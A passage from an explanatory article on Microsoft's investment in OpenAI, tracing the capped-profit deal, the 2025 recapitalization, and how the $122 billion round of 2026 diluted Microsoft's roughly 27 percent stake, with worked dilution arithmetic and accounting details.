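# Microsoft's stake in OpenAI after the $122 billion funding round of 2026

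## How did Microsoft come to own part of OpenAI?

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for the chatbot ChatGPT. Microsoft, which sells Windows, Office and a cloud-computing service called Azure, has invested in it since 2019 and by late 2025 owned about 27 percent of it. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round on March 31, 2026. Two days later Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, said Microsoft aimed to have state-of-the-art models of its own by 2027. Whether this was a response to the funding round depends a good deal on what kind of owner Microsoft was. For most of the partnership it was an unusual one, because it had supplied most of the money but held no ordinary shares and had nobody on the board.

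A stake is the percentage of a company's equity that an owner holds, and a valuation is a price for the whole company. No stock exchange sets that price for a private company such as OpenAI, so people usually infer it from the terms on which the latest investors bought in. An owner with 27 percent of a company valued at $500 billion has a stake worth $135 billion on paper.

An ownership percentage also depends on which shares are counted. Young companies often sell investors notes or special interests that later turn into ordinary shares. Suppose a company has 80 ordinary shares, one owner has 27 of them, and other investors hold notes that will convert into 20 more. The owner has about 34 percent of the existing shares, but 27 percent on an as-converted basis, which treats every convertible holding as already converted into ordinary shares. When a company issues new shares to other people,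 an existing owner's percentage falls even if the owner sells nothing. Investors call this dilution.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Training one takes enormous computing power, and OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, sought investors to pay for that power.

### The investments of 2019, 2021 and 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In March 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, saying it expected to need billions of dollars for computing and staff (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. It also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling technology short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI used AGI to mean a system that could master more fields than any one human, each to expert level.

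Microsoft's own reasons for investing became public seven years later, at a trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder of OpenAI, had sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft, alleging that they had turned a charity into a business for private gain. One exhibit, which the technology news site GeekWire described, was a June 2019 memo in which Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the $1 billion investment. Scott wrote that Google had pulled ahead using its own training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to build a frontier program alone without great delay and risk, so from the beginning the investment was at least partly a substitute for one. Scott also wanted a customer that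 would push Azure hard enough to show what Microsoft had to build next.

A second investment, whose size is the least certain in the series, followed in March 2021. Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, confirmed the date in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) but withheld the amount as commercially confidential. *Microsoft Strengthens OpenAI Partnership with Further Investment* (2023), from Redmond Channel Partner, put the amount at $2 billion, which fits the total.

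Microsoft's third and by far largest investment, $10 billion, came in January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI (2023) announced it as "multi-billion" without giving the sum. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had misgivings about the deal. In April 2022, while Microsoft was preparing it, he wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had partnered with the young Microsoft on the personal computer, and Microsoft later outgrew it. GeekWire reported that Nadella, testifying in court, called the investment a "one-way door" because Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for OpenAI and a second for itself, which left its own AI teams short of computing power.

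The three investments add up to the $13 billion that most accounts give. That is the amount Microsoft committed, and it paid the money out slowly. It had funded $11.6 billion by September 30, 2025, according to a Microsoft filing quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Some counts are higher because Microsoft also joined an OpenAI funding round in October 2024, reportedly with another $750 million, GeekWire noted. That would explain the $13.8 billion that GeekWire used a year later.

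### A claim on limited profits

None of this money bought ordinary shares, because OpenAI had set up its subsidiary as a "capped-profit" company. Each investor agreed to a maximum return, and anything OpenAI earned beyond the combined maximums belonged to the nonprofit, which also kept control. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. According to Fortune (2019), Microsoft was not in that first round, so the 100-times cap never applied to it.

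Outsiders could only guess at Microsoft's cap until the trial, where Musk's lawyer questioned Nadella in May 2026 about a memo on the new investment that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent the board in January 2023. Bloomberg Law reported in *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) that Microsoft had aimed for a $92 billion return. Luciano-Adams (2026) explained in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that the $92 billion was a "target redemption amount" under the contract. Every investor had one, and the remaining profits would go to the nonprofit only after OpenAI had paid all of these amounts.

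The $92 billion was the most Microsoft could collect under the terms at the time if OpenAI did extremely well, so it was less of a forecast than the headlines suggest. It was still an ambitious ceiling, about seven times the $13 billion. The Asia Business Daily's *Microsoft Expects $92 Billion Profit from OpenAI Investment* puts OpenAI's total value in 2023 at about $29 billion, less than a third of the most Microsoft could receive.

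David Schizer, a tax and nonprofit scholar and an expert witness for Musk, said the targets of all investors added up to $275 billion. Microsoft's target was about a third of that. He put the nonprofit's target at $6.08 billion, which was 100 times the $60.8 million at which the agreement valued its intellectual property.

If OpenAI had paid out $275 billion in profits under these terms, Microsoft would have received $92 billion. If it had paid out $1 trillion, Microsoft would still have received $92 billion, and the extra $725 billion would have gone to the nonprofit. An ordinary shareholder with 27 percent of the company would have been entitled to $270 billion of that $1 trillion.

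From 2025 the targets were to rise in the investors' favor, by 20 percent a year on top of inflation, until OpenAI met them. At that rate, before inflation, the $92 billion cap would have doubled in just under four years and reached about $570 billion after ten years without a payment. If OpenAI had matured slowly, it might never have caught up with the cap. Schizer objected that each increase in the targets reduced what the nonprofit would otherwise get.

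Nadella did not dispute the figures but objected to how Musk's lawyer presented them. He said one should write "92," or "zero," or "negative," because Microsoft could have lost all the money and had also spent heavily on computing beyond the $13 billion. Michael Wetter, who leads corporate development at Microsoft, testified that total spending related to OpenAI, including Azure infrastructure and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026, GeekWire reported. Comparing the $92 billion with $13 billion makes the deal look better than it was, but comparing it with $100 billion would make it look worse, because Microsoft also sells the use of that infrastructure.

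### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits came with voting rights that covered only the usual protections for a financial investor. The nonprofit ran OpenAI through a management company that it wholly owned. The 2019 and 2021 agreements allowed Microsoft to name a director of the nonprofit, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right.

On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive and as a director. The board had six members, three of them OpenAI executives and three outsiders. It also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, from his board seat. The board did not consult Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and gave it less than an hour's notice of the public announcement.

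Microsoft could not reverse the board's decision to remove Altman, so by the next day Nadella had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to house the departing team. On the evening of November 19, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research lab. On November 20, a large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to resign and move to Microsoft unless the board brought Altman back and stepped down. On the morning of November 21, Microsoft confirmed publicly that it would hire any of them. That evening, OpenAI announced Altman's return and a largely new board.

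Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, testified that Microsoft's job offers made the staff's threats far more credible and gave Altman much more leverage, according to Luciano-Adams. The Competition and Markets Authority, which opened an inquiry because of these events and read internal documents from both companies, similarly found that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. It also found that Altman, the other executives and the staff each played an important part, and that Microsoft had little direct contact with the board.

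The regulator gave less weight to Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors, which it called indirect and not decisive. The trial complicates this a little, because Nadella acknowledged objecting to two candidates, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene and the investor Bing Gordon, over their ties to competitors. Another person he suggested, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later joined the board. Musk's lawyers took this as proof that Microsoft had picked the nonprofit's directors. Nadella replied, GeekWire reported, that Altman and other insiders had asked for the input and that the board was free to ignore it. His reply probably describes Microsoft's formal rights correctly, but it seems to understate somewhat the company's influence that week.

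British merger law distinguishes "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, from "de facto control", the ability to determine it. In March 2025 the British regulator concluded that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. It noted that OpenAI had found new investors, made deals with other companies and arranged computing power elsewhere, sometimes against Microsoft's interests. After the crisis, Microsoft also had a non-voting observer on the nonprofit's board, but only from December 2023 to July 2024.

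Microsoft's one important formal power was an effective right to approve major corporate transactions. Wetter confirmed this under cross-examination and agreed that Microsoft had at one point supplied 98 percent of the capital in the for-profit company. Wetter also said Microsoft had never refused a request. The right was no help when the board suddenly fired OpenAI's chief executive, but it mattered a great deal for OpenAI's next goal, which was to change its legal structure.

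### The recapitalization of October 2025

Capped profits had become an obstacle to raising money. In October 2024 OpenAI sold $6.6 billion of convertible interests to investors including Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Nvidia. That December its board announced a plan to raise capital on more conventional terms by turning the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has ordinary shares but also a stated public purpose. Nobody outside the negotiations yet knew how large Microsoft's share would be.

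The talks took most of a year and, according to Fortune, strained relations between the companies. OpenAI also had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. Delaware's attorney general issued a statement of no objection, and California's agreed not to oppose the plan in court after winning concessions on safety and the use of charitable assets.

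OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. The capped-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it and received about 26 percent of the equity. Microsoft's capped claim became an uncapped stake, and a new contract between the companies revised Microsoft's license and cloud rights at the same time. In a joint statement with Microsoft, OpenAI (2025) put the stake at roughly 27 percent on an as-converted diluted basis, counting the holdings of employees, investors and the Foundation, and valued it at approximately $135 billion. Those two figures imply that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

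Microsoft thus gave up a claim capped at $92 billion plus yearly increases, which OpenAI could pay only from future profits. In return it got equity worth more than that on paper, whose value would keep rising if OpenAI's did. Nadella suggested in court that Microsoft, as an early backer, might have expected a larger share if OpenAI had become a regular company. That is hard to test. Microsoft already owned slightly more of the company than the Foundation did, though the Foundation still controlled it.

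According to the joint statement, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. The companies did not explain how they calculated that figure, but it is close to the third of all investor targets that Microsoft held under the 2023 terms. The drop from 32.5 to 27 percent implies that newer investors had taken about a sixth of the enlarged company. The true fraction may be somewhat smaller, because the companies described only the 27 percent figure as "diluted," and part of the drop could come from counting employee equity more fully.

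Dilution had begun before 2026, but the new structure made it a more direct concern. The old contract set the maximum Microsoft could receive as a sum of money, and a new investor could delay its payment but not reduce it. With ordinary equity, Microsoft owns a smaller percentage of OpenAI each time the company sells new shares and Microsoft does not buy its proportional part of them.

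## How much has the $122 billion round shrunk the stake?

Microsoft's stake should fall from about 27 percent to about 23 percent once OpenAI has issued all the shares it agreed to sell in the round. The percentage Microsoft reports has fallen more slowly. It was still about 27 percent on March 31, 2026, the day the round closed, and about 25 percent three months later. The gap probably comes mostly from the timing of payments, but OpenAI does not publish the share register needed to check this.

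### The round and its investors

OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment on February 27, 2026, and closed the round on March 31 at $122 billion, according to investingLive's *OpenAI lands record $122 billion raise ahead of expected blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave a post-money valuation of $852 billion, which includes the new investment. Subtracting the $122 billion leaves a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, 46 percent more than the roughly $500 billion that the recapitalization implied five months earlier.

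Three companies promised 90 percent of the money. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion. Nvidia, whose chips run most of OpenAI's models, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to invest $30 billion each. Only $15 billion of Amazon's investment was unconditional. The other $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026).

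Particle.news' *OpenAI Closes $122 Billion Round at $852 Billion Valuation* reports that the last $12 billion came from a wider group of investors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the asset managers Fidelity and BlackRock, and Singapore's state investor Temasek. Individuals invested more than $3 billion through their banks, a channel OpenAI had not opened before.

OpenAI called the $122 billion "committed capital", which means investors have promised to pay it. A company normally issues shares only when the money arrives, so Microsoft's stake may not be fully diluted until months after the round closes. OpenAI also increased a credit line to about $4.7 billion but had not drawn on it. Using the credit line would not dilute Microsoft's stake, because the banks would receive interest and no shares.

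### What the arithmetic implies

Some press coverage in early April 2026 remarked that the round could shrink Microsoft's stake. "Could" was cautious. The stake was bound to shrink unless Microsoft made a very large purchase. How far it shrinks follows from a short formula:

new share = old share × pre-money valuation ÷ post-money valuation

To see why it works, imagine that OpenAI had exactly 1,000 shares before the round and that Microsoft owned 270 of them. At a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, each share costs $730 million. New investors with $122 billion can buy about 167 shares at that price, which brings the total to 1,167. Microsoft still has its 270 shares, but they are now 23.1 percent of the company. The formula is a shortcut to the same answer:

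27% × 730 ÷ 852 = 23.1%

Microsoft would thus lose 3.9 percentage points, or about one-seventh of its stake. This is a slightly smaller proportion than it lost when its stake fell from 32.5 to 27 percent. Any other owner who bought no new shares would also lose about one-seventh. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, would go from about 26 percent to about 22, still slightly behind Microsoft.

The new stake can't be calculated exactly to a decimal place, because Microsoft and OpenAI gave the old stake only as "roughly" 27 percent. An old stake anywhere from 26.5 to 27.5 percent would round to 27, which puts the new stake between 22.7 and 23.6 percent. If OpenAI had raised the same $122 billion at a pre-money valuation of $500 billion, it would have had to issue far more shares, and Microsoft would have ended up with 21.7 percent. The rise in OpenAI's valuation since October 2025 therefore reduced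 Microsoft's dilution by about one and a half percentage points.

To stay at 27 percent, Microsoft would have had to buy 27 percent of the new shares, for about $33 billion. This assumes that its purchase replaced part of what others invested in the $122 billion round. If other investors had still put in the full $122 billion, Microsoft would have had to add about $45 billion, because its own purchase would have increased the number of new shares.

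Even the lower figure is two and a half times everything Microsoft had committed to OpenAI since 2019, but Microsoft could have afforded it. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on June 30, lists net income of $133.7 billion, about four times the lower figure.

### Did Microsoft buy any of the new shares?

OpenAI mentioned "continued participation from our long-term partner, Microsoft" in its announcement, and Particle.news reported that Microsoft had invested an undisclosed sum. This appears to conflict with Microsoft's accounts, which show no change in the total it has committed to OpenAI.

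Microsoft reports this total every quarter, along with how much of it it has paid. Windows Central quoted the September 2025 figures, and Game Industry Library (2026) summarized the December figures. *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (om.co, 2026) gives the March 2026 figures, which come from the quarterly report that covers the closing of the round.

| Date | Stake, as-converted | Total committed | Paid so far | Source |
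|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | before the recapitalization | $13 billion | $11.6 billion | Windows Central |
| December 31, 2025 | about 27% | $13 billion | $11.7 billion | Game Industry Library |
| March 31, 2026 | about 27% | $13 billion | $11.8 billion | om.co |
| June 30, 2026 | about 25% | $13.0 billion | $11.9 billion | Microsoft |

Microsoft paid OpenAI roughly $0.1 billion a quarter before the round and about the same in the quarter after it. None of these payments looks like a new investment. The simplest reading is that Microsoft bought very little, or that OpenAI was being courteous to an existing partner that was still paying off its earlier commitments.

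The accounts are not conclusive, though. The $13 billion does not seem to include the $750 million that Microsoft reportedly put into the October 2024 round, so it may also leave out another purchase of this kind.

The other investments limit how much Microsoft could have bought. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank account for $110 billion of the $122 billion, and individuals supplied more than $3 billion. That leaves less than $9 billion for Microsoft and the 24 other investors that OpenAI named. Each $1 billion bought about 0.12 percent of OpenAI. Even if Microsoft had supplied the entire $9 billion, which nobody has suggested, its stake would have been 24.2 percent. A purchase of $750 million, like the one in 2024, would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point.

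Microsoft may well have taken part in the round, but it cannot have bought enough to keep its stake at 27 percent, or even 25 percent.

### Why Microsoft still reported 25 percent

Microsoft has reported two figures since the round, both higher than 23.1 percent. The March figure is easier to explain because the round closed on the last day of the quarter. If Microsoft held exactly 27 percent beforehand, OpenAI could have issued only about $14 billion of new shares before the stake fell below 26.5 percent and rounded to 26. The "about 27 percent" reported for March 31 therefore leaves out nearly all of the shares issued in the round.

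Microsoft wrote in its annual report that it had an "approximate 25% interest" as of June 30, down from 27 percent. It said its proportionate ownership had decreased during the year because of the recapitalization "and other funding activity". The drop rules out one explanation for why the stake has shrunk slowly, that Microsoft had a contractual right to free extra shares whenever OpenAI raised money. Full protection of that sort would have kept the stake at 27 percent.

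Rounding cannot explain the difference either. Even if the stake began at 27.5 percent, the top of the range, the whole round would have reduced it to 23.6 percent, which nobody would normally round up to 25.

Other share issues, at least of the usual kind, can't explain the puzzle either. OpenAI may have issued more shares to employees or used shares to buy companies, but that would have pushed Microsoft's stake below 23.1% and made the puzzle worse.

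Payment in stages fits much better. If OpenAI issues shares only as investors pay, Microsoft's percentage falls with each payment, and the formula can be applied each time. The table below assumes a starting stake of exactly 27 percent and a pre-money valuation of $730 billion.

| New money for which OpenAI has issued shares | Microsoft's stake |
|---|---|
| none | 27.0% |
| $43 billion | 25.5% |
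| $58 billion | 25.0% |
| $75 billion | 24.5% |
| $87 billion (all but Amazon's conditional $35 billion) | 24.1% |
| $122 billion | 23.1% |

On these assumptions, "about 25 percent" means that Microsoft was counting between $43 billion and $75 billion of new money, or around half of the round. Amazon's conditional $35 billion is the obvious candidate for the missing part, but leaving it out brings the stake only to 24.1 percent, which would ordinarily round to 24. Some other money was probably missing as well. For example, if one of the two $30 billion commitments had also been unpaid, the new money would have come to $57 billion and Microsoft's stake to 25.0 percent, though other combinations of payments would fit equally well.

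A delay in Microsoft's bookkeeping may have played a part. Microsoft accounts for OpenAI by the equity method, under which an investor records its share of another company's gains and losses. According to its annual report, Microsoft can record these results up to three months late when the other company's finances are not available in time. If the ownership percentages also lag by three months, the March figure reflects the stake at the end of December, before the round, and the June figure reflects it on the day the round closed.

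This may not matter much. The rule covers the recording of gains and losses, and Microsoft does not say that it applies to the percentage stake or that OpenAI is one of the investments it records late. Microsoft also makes an exception for events that materially affect its accounts, which it records in the period when they happen.

A delay alone would not produce 25 percent. Microsoft would have reported 27 percent if it had missed the round entirely and 23 percent if it had counted all of it. A figure in between requires that OpenAI had issued only some of the shares, so investors must have been paying in stages whether or not there was a delay. The delay affects only the date by which they had paid for about half of the round, which could be the end of March or the end of June.

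A difference in counting may explain a little of the rest. The 27 percent figure from October 2025 was diluted, but Microsoft's annual report describes its percentages only as "as-converted". If Microsoft leaves out shares that OpenAI has promised to employees but not yet issued, its percentages would be slightly too high. The effect cannot have been large at the end of 2025, when both ways of counting gave about 27 percent.

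### Amazon's payment and the leaked ownership table

Amazon has apparently made the largest outstanding payment. On July 31 the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon had completed its $50 billion investment and held roughly 5 percent of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. OpenAI had not gone public, so either it had reached the technological milestone or Amazon had paid without insisting on its conditions.

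This makes it unlikely that Microsoft's June figure already included all of Amazon's money. If it did, it could have included only about $25 billion of the $72 billion the other investors had promised. More likely, Amazon paid the last part around or after the end of June, or Microsoft used older information. Either way, the main reason for a figure above 23 percent no longer applied by August.

The 5 percent figure for Amazon's stake is a bit low. At the price of the March round, $50 billion would buy 5.9 percent of OpenAI, which most people would round to 6. OpenAI may have issued many other shares in the meantime, but to reduce Amazon's stake from 5.9 to 5.0 percent, it would have had to increase its share count by another 17 percent, as much as in the whole $122 billion round. A much simpler explanation is that a newspaper rounded the figure down. Another possibility is that Amazon paid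 a higher price for its conditional shares, because OpenAI's valuation had risen by then, and so received fewer of them.

If Amazon holds exactly 5 percent for that reason, Microsoft's stake after the full round is 23.3 percent instead of 23.1. Wikipedia's ownership table for OpenAI also lists Microsoft at 23.3 percent, but the match may be a coincidence, since a starting stake of 27.2 percent would give the same number without a special price for Amazon. Microsoft reports only whole percentages, so Wikipedia's figure is probably someone's calculation and adds little independent support for the formula.

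An ownership table that circulated on X in the days after the round is harder to reconcile with the formula. Particle.news' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft’s Big Stake* presented it as a leak but also called it "reconstructed", which suggests someone pieced it together from other information. The table lists Microsoft at close to 27 percent, with a paper return in the high teens on about $13 billion, and Altman with no equity.

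Judging by the return, the author probably multiplied Microsoft's percentage from before the round by the valuation from after it. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 27 percent stake is worth 17.7 times $13 billion, which is in the high teens, while a 23.1 percent stake is worth only 15.1 times $13 billion. Using the older percentage overstates Microsoft's holding by about a sixth. The table is therefore poor evidence that Microsoft escaped dilution, and Microsoft's own figure for June contradicts it.

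### Listing plans and the next dilution

OpenAI is already trying to sell more shares. When it closed the March round, many people expected it to list on a stock exchange later in 2026. Altman ruled that out in September, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" and moving the date to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026). By early December, the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

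Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, links the postponement to the stock market debut of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The debut can only partly explain the postponement, because Anthropic listed in November, two months after Altman announced the delay.

OpenAI turned to private investors again instead of listing its shares. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and it later cut the amount to at most $20 billion. The $1.25 trillion figure is pre-money, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026).

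The round was still open at the start of December. Citing six people familiar with it, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and had given investors more time to commit (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). One financial adviser said that no wealthy clients had shown interest. In March, individuals had invested more than $3 billion.

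For Microsoft's percentage, this round hardly matters. Suppose that OpenAI raises the full $20 billion at a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, that Microsoft buys nothing, and that its stake beforehand is 23.1 percent:

23.1% × 1,250 ÷ 1,270 = 22.8%

If OpenAI raises only the $11 billion it has secured, Microsoft's stake would be 22.9 percent. Microsoft could avoid the loss by buying about $4.6 billion of the new shares. The effect is small because dilution depends on the size of a round relative to the company's valuation. In March OpenAI raised an amount equal to 17 percent of its pre-money valuation, and this time it is seeking less than 2 percent.

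A listing could reduce Microsoft's stake further, depending on how many new shares OpenAI sells. Sales by existing shareholders would not dilute it. OpenAI has not announced an amount, but Anthropic raised more than $100 billion in its debut. If OpenAI followed the $20 billion round by selling $100 billion of new shares at a pre-money valuation of $1.27 trillion, Microsoft's stake would drop from 22.8 to 21.1 percent. At that valuation, OpenAI could sell about $176 billion of new shares before the stake fell to 20 percent.

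Most of the uncertainty is in the price. Kitson notes that some analysts think OpenAI may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless markets improve. If it listed at a pre-money valuation of $850 billion, close to the price of the March round, the same $100 billion sale would reduce Microsoft's stake to 20.4 percent. OpenAI had an operating loss of around $13.5 billion in a single quarter, so it has little freedom to wait for a better price. Further dilution is therefore likely, but Microsoft would lose another seventh of its stake at once only if OpenAI raised another round on the scale of March 2026 or sold shares at a much lower valuation.

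## Did the dilution cost Microsoft money?

The dilution did not cost Microsoft money at the price the new investors paid. Microsoft will own a smaller percentage of OpenAI, but OpenAI will have $122 billion more, and the two effects cancel out. Microsoft did give up part of its claim on OpenAI's later growth. Microsoft's published profits are a poor guide to the dilution's effects, because they leave out the stake's market value and can rise when the percentage falls.

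### What the stake is worth

The stake is worth the same before the round and after OpenAI has issued all the new shares:

27% × $730 billion = $197 billion

23.1% × $852 billion = $197 billion

The two results must match because each new share brings in as much cash as the investors agreed an old share was worth. The value per share stays the same, and Microsoft has as many shares as before. Payment in stages doesn't change this. With $58 billion paid in, Microsoft would own 25 percent of a company worth $788 billion at the same share price, so its stake would again be worth $197 billion.

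Microsoft's stake gained about $62 billion between October 2025 and March 2026, all of it from OpenAI's higher valuation. If OpenAI had raised the same $122 billion at October's valuation of $500 billion, Microsoft would have owned 21.7 percent of a $622 billion company, a stake still worth $135 billion.

| Price used | Value of OpenAI | Microsoft's stake | Value of the stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recapitalization, October 2025 | $500 billion | 27% | $135 billion |
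| Just before the March 2026 round | $730 billion | 27% | $197 billion |
| After the whole round | $852 billion | 23.1% | $197 billion |
| OpenAI's asking price, late 2026 | $1,250 billion | 23.1% | $289 billion |

The last row is the least solid, since it is only an asking price.

All of this assumes that the March price was fair. Suppose OpenAI was worth $1 trillion before the round. Microsoft's stake would have gone from 27 percent, worth $270 billion, to 23.1 percent, worth about $260 billion, so OpenAI's sale of shares at too low a price would have cost Microsoft some $10 billion. If OpenAI was worth only $500 billion, Microsoft would have gained about $9 billion at the new investors' expense. The higher asking price later in the year is only weak evidence that the March investors got a bargain, because OpenAI's business had changed by then.

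### A smaller part of later growth

Dilution costs Microsoft part of OpenAI's gains after the round. For every $100 billion that OpenAI gains in value, Microsoft gains $23.1 billion instead of $27 billion, so the cost grows as OpenAI's value rises. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 27 percent stake would be worth about $338 billion, or $48 billion more than Microsoft's actual holding.

Microsoft would have had to spend about $33 billion in March to stay at 27 percent, so only about $15 billion of that $48 billion is missed profit on paper. Microsoft also had other uses for the money. Its capital expenditures were $41 billion in April to June 2026 alone, according to its July earnings call (Microsoft, 2026).

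OpenAI also probably would not have grown as much without the investment. *openai july revenue beats entire q2 performance* reports that OpenAI told investors in February it was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion on computing by 2030. A company with operating losses can hardly pay for that from its own revenue. Microsoft gains if the round makes OpenAI at least 17 percent more valuable than it would otherwise have been, because 23.1 percent of the larger company is then worth more than 27 percent of the smaller one. The cash alone adds that much value on the first day, but whether the gain lasts depends on how well OpenAI spends the money.

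### Why $197 billion is not cash

The March investors bought about 14 percent of OpenAI. The valuation applies their price to all the other shares, but that doesn't mean anyone would buy those shares at that price. Microsoft's stake is worth far more on paper than the whole March round, and in the autumn OpenAI had trouble finding buyers for $20 billion of shares, about a tenth of the value of Microsoft's stake. Microsoft would almost certainly have to accept a lower price if it tried to sell everything at once. It would also owe tax, which could come to roughly $40 billion at the 21 percent federal rate.

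CNBC reported during the summer that OpenAI was under pressure to justify the $852 billion valuation as it considered a stock market listing. A listing would give the shares a daily price and many more potential buyers, though Microsoft's stake is so large that it would still take a long time to sell.

The new shares may also be worth more than Microsoft's. Investors in private companies often negotiate a liquidation preference, the right to get their money back before other owners receive anything if the company closes or is sold. If the March investors have this right and Microsoft doesn't, valuing Microsoft's shares at the price those investors paid overstates its stake, because a share with this protection is worth more than one without it.

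### How Microsoft accounts for the stake

Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake under the equity method, so it does not report the $197 billion in its accounts. American accounting rules generally require this method when an investor has significant influence over a company, which they presume at about 20 percent ownership. In contrast, Microsoft generally records listed shares at their market price. It carries many private holdings at cost and adjusts the figure when someone buys similar shares at a different price.

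Under the equity method, an investor ordinarily records its stake at the price it paid, adjusted only for its share of the other company's profits and losses, so a higher valuation does not change the recorded amount.

Microsoft recorded a pre-tax loss of $19 million on OpenAI for January to March 2026, according to the notes to its accounts for that quarter (Microsoft, 2026). om.co wrote, incorrectly, that Microsoft marks the stake up to the latest funding valuation and books the markup as other income. That would have produced a gain of about $62 billion for the quarter, when the valuation rose from $500 billion to $730 billion.

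Microsoft's balance sheet carried all its equity-method holdings, including the OpenAI stake, at a combined $12.0 billion on June 30, 2026, up from $6.0 billion a year earlier. The stake's book value is therefore at most about a sixteenth of its market value.

Microsoft uses a variant of the equity method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. It gives the reason in its annual report: its rights in a liquidation differ from its ownership percentage. Its accountants imagine that OpenAI closes at the end of the quarter, and they work out what Microsoft would receive:

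1. They take OpenAI's net assets, which are everything it owns minus everything it owes, at the amounts in its books.
2. They divide this sum among the owners in the order that the owners' agreements require.
3. They subtract what Microsoft would have received at the end of the previous quarter.
4. They leave out any money that Microsoft itself paid in or took out in the meantime. The rest is Microsoft's gain or loss.

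A company's books leave out most of what its investors pay for, such as expected profits and the value of a brand like ChatGPT. OpenAI's net assets are therefore much smaller than its valuation, which is why dilution can produce a profit.

Suppose OpenAI has net assets of $20 billion, of which Microsoft would receive 27 percent, or $5.4 billion. New investors then pay in $30 billion, and Microsoft's stake falls to 26 percent. OpenAI now has net assets of $50 billion, of which Microsoft would receive $13 billion. Microsoft books the $7.6 billion increase in its claim as a dilution gain, even though it sold nothing and received no cash.

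The paper gain comes from the new investors. If their $30 billion reduces Microsoft's stake by only one percentage point, from 27 to 26 percent, they must have valued OpenAI at about $780 billion before the investment. Their 3.7 percent of the company afterwards gives them a claim to $1.9 billion of its net assets. The other $28 billion they paid increases the claims of the older owners, and Microsoft's 27 percent of that is $7.6 billion. The new investors accept this because they are buying a share of future profits. The market value of Microsoft's stake has not changed, since 27 percent of $780 billion and 26 percent of $810 billion are both about $211 billion.

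If OpenAI then loses $10 billion, its net assets fall to $40 billion and Microsoft books a loss of $2.6 billion. In a quarter when OpenAI raises money and also makes a loss, Microsoft reports only the net result.

Liquidation preferences can change the answer. If the new investors in the example had the right to be repaid first, they would take $30 billion of the $50 billion and leave $20 billion for the older owners. Microsoft would receive 27 percent of that, or $5.4 billion, the same as before, so it would book no dilution gain even though its percentage would have fallen just as far.

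For the same reason, nobody can reliably work out OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's. Windows Central relayed an estimate that OpenAI lost $11.5 billion in July to September 2025, the figure you get by dividing Microsoft's $3.1 billion loss by 27 percent. But the $3.1 billion was after tax, and the 27 percent stake dates from the recapitalization, after the quarter ended. A change in Microsoft's liquidation claim also need not be a fixed percentage of OpenAI's loss. The estimate may still be roughly right.

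### What Microsoft has gained and lost in its accounts

Microsoft's losses on OpenAI grew each year before the recapitalization. According to Microsoft's annual report, they were $1.5 billion before tax in fiscal 2024 and $4.8 billion in fiscal 2025, which ended in June 2025. In fiscal 2026, Microsoft had a net gain of $6.5 billion, mainly because of the dilution gain from the recapitalization. Over the three years, the gains exceeded the losses by $0.2 billion, although the market value of the stake had grown to nearly $200 billion.

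The fiscal 2026 gain was $5.0 billion after tax, or $0.67 a share. That was less than 4 percent of Microsoft's profit for the year, and nearly all the movement came in the first two quarters.

| Period | Effect of OpenAI on net income, after tax | Effect per share |
|---|---|---|
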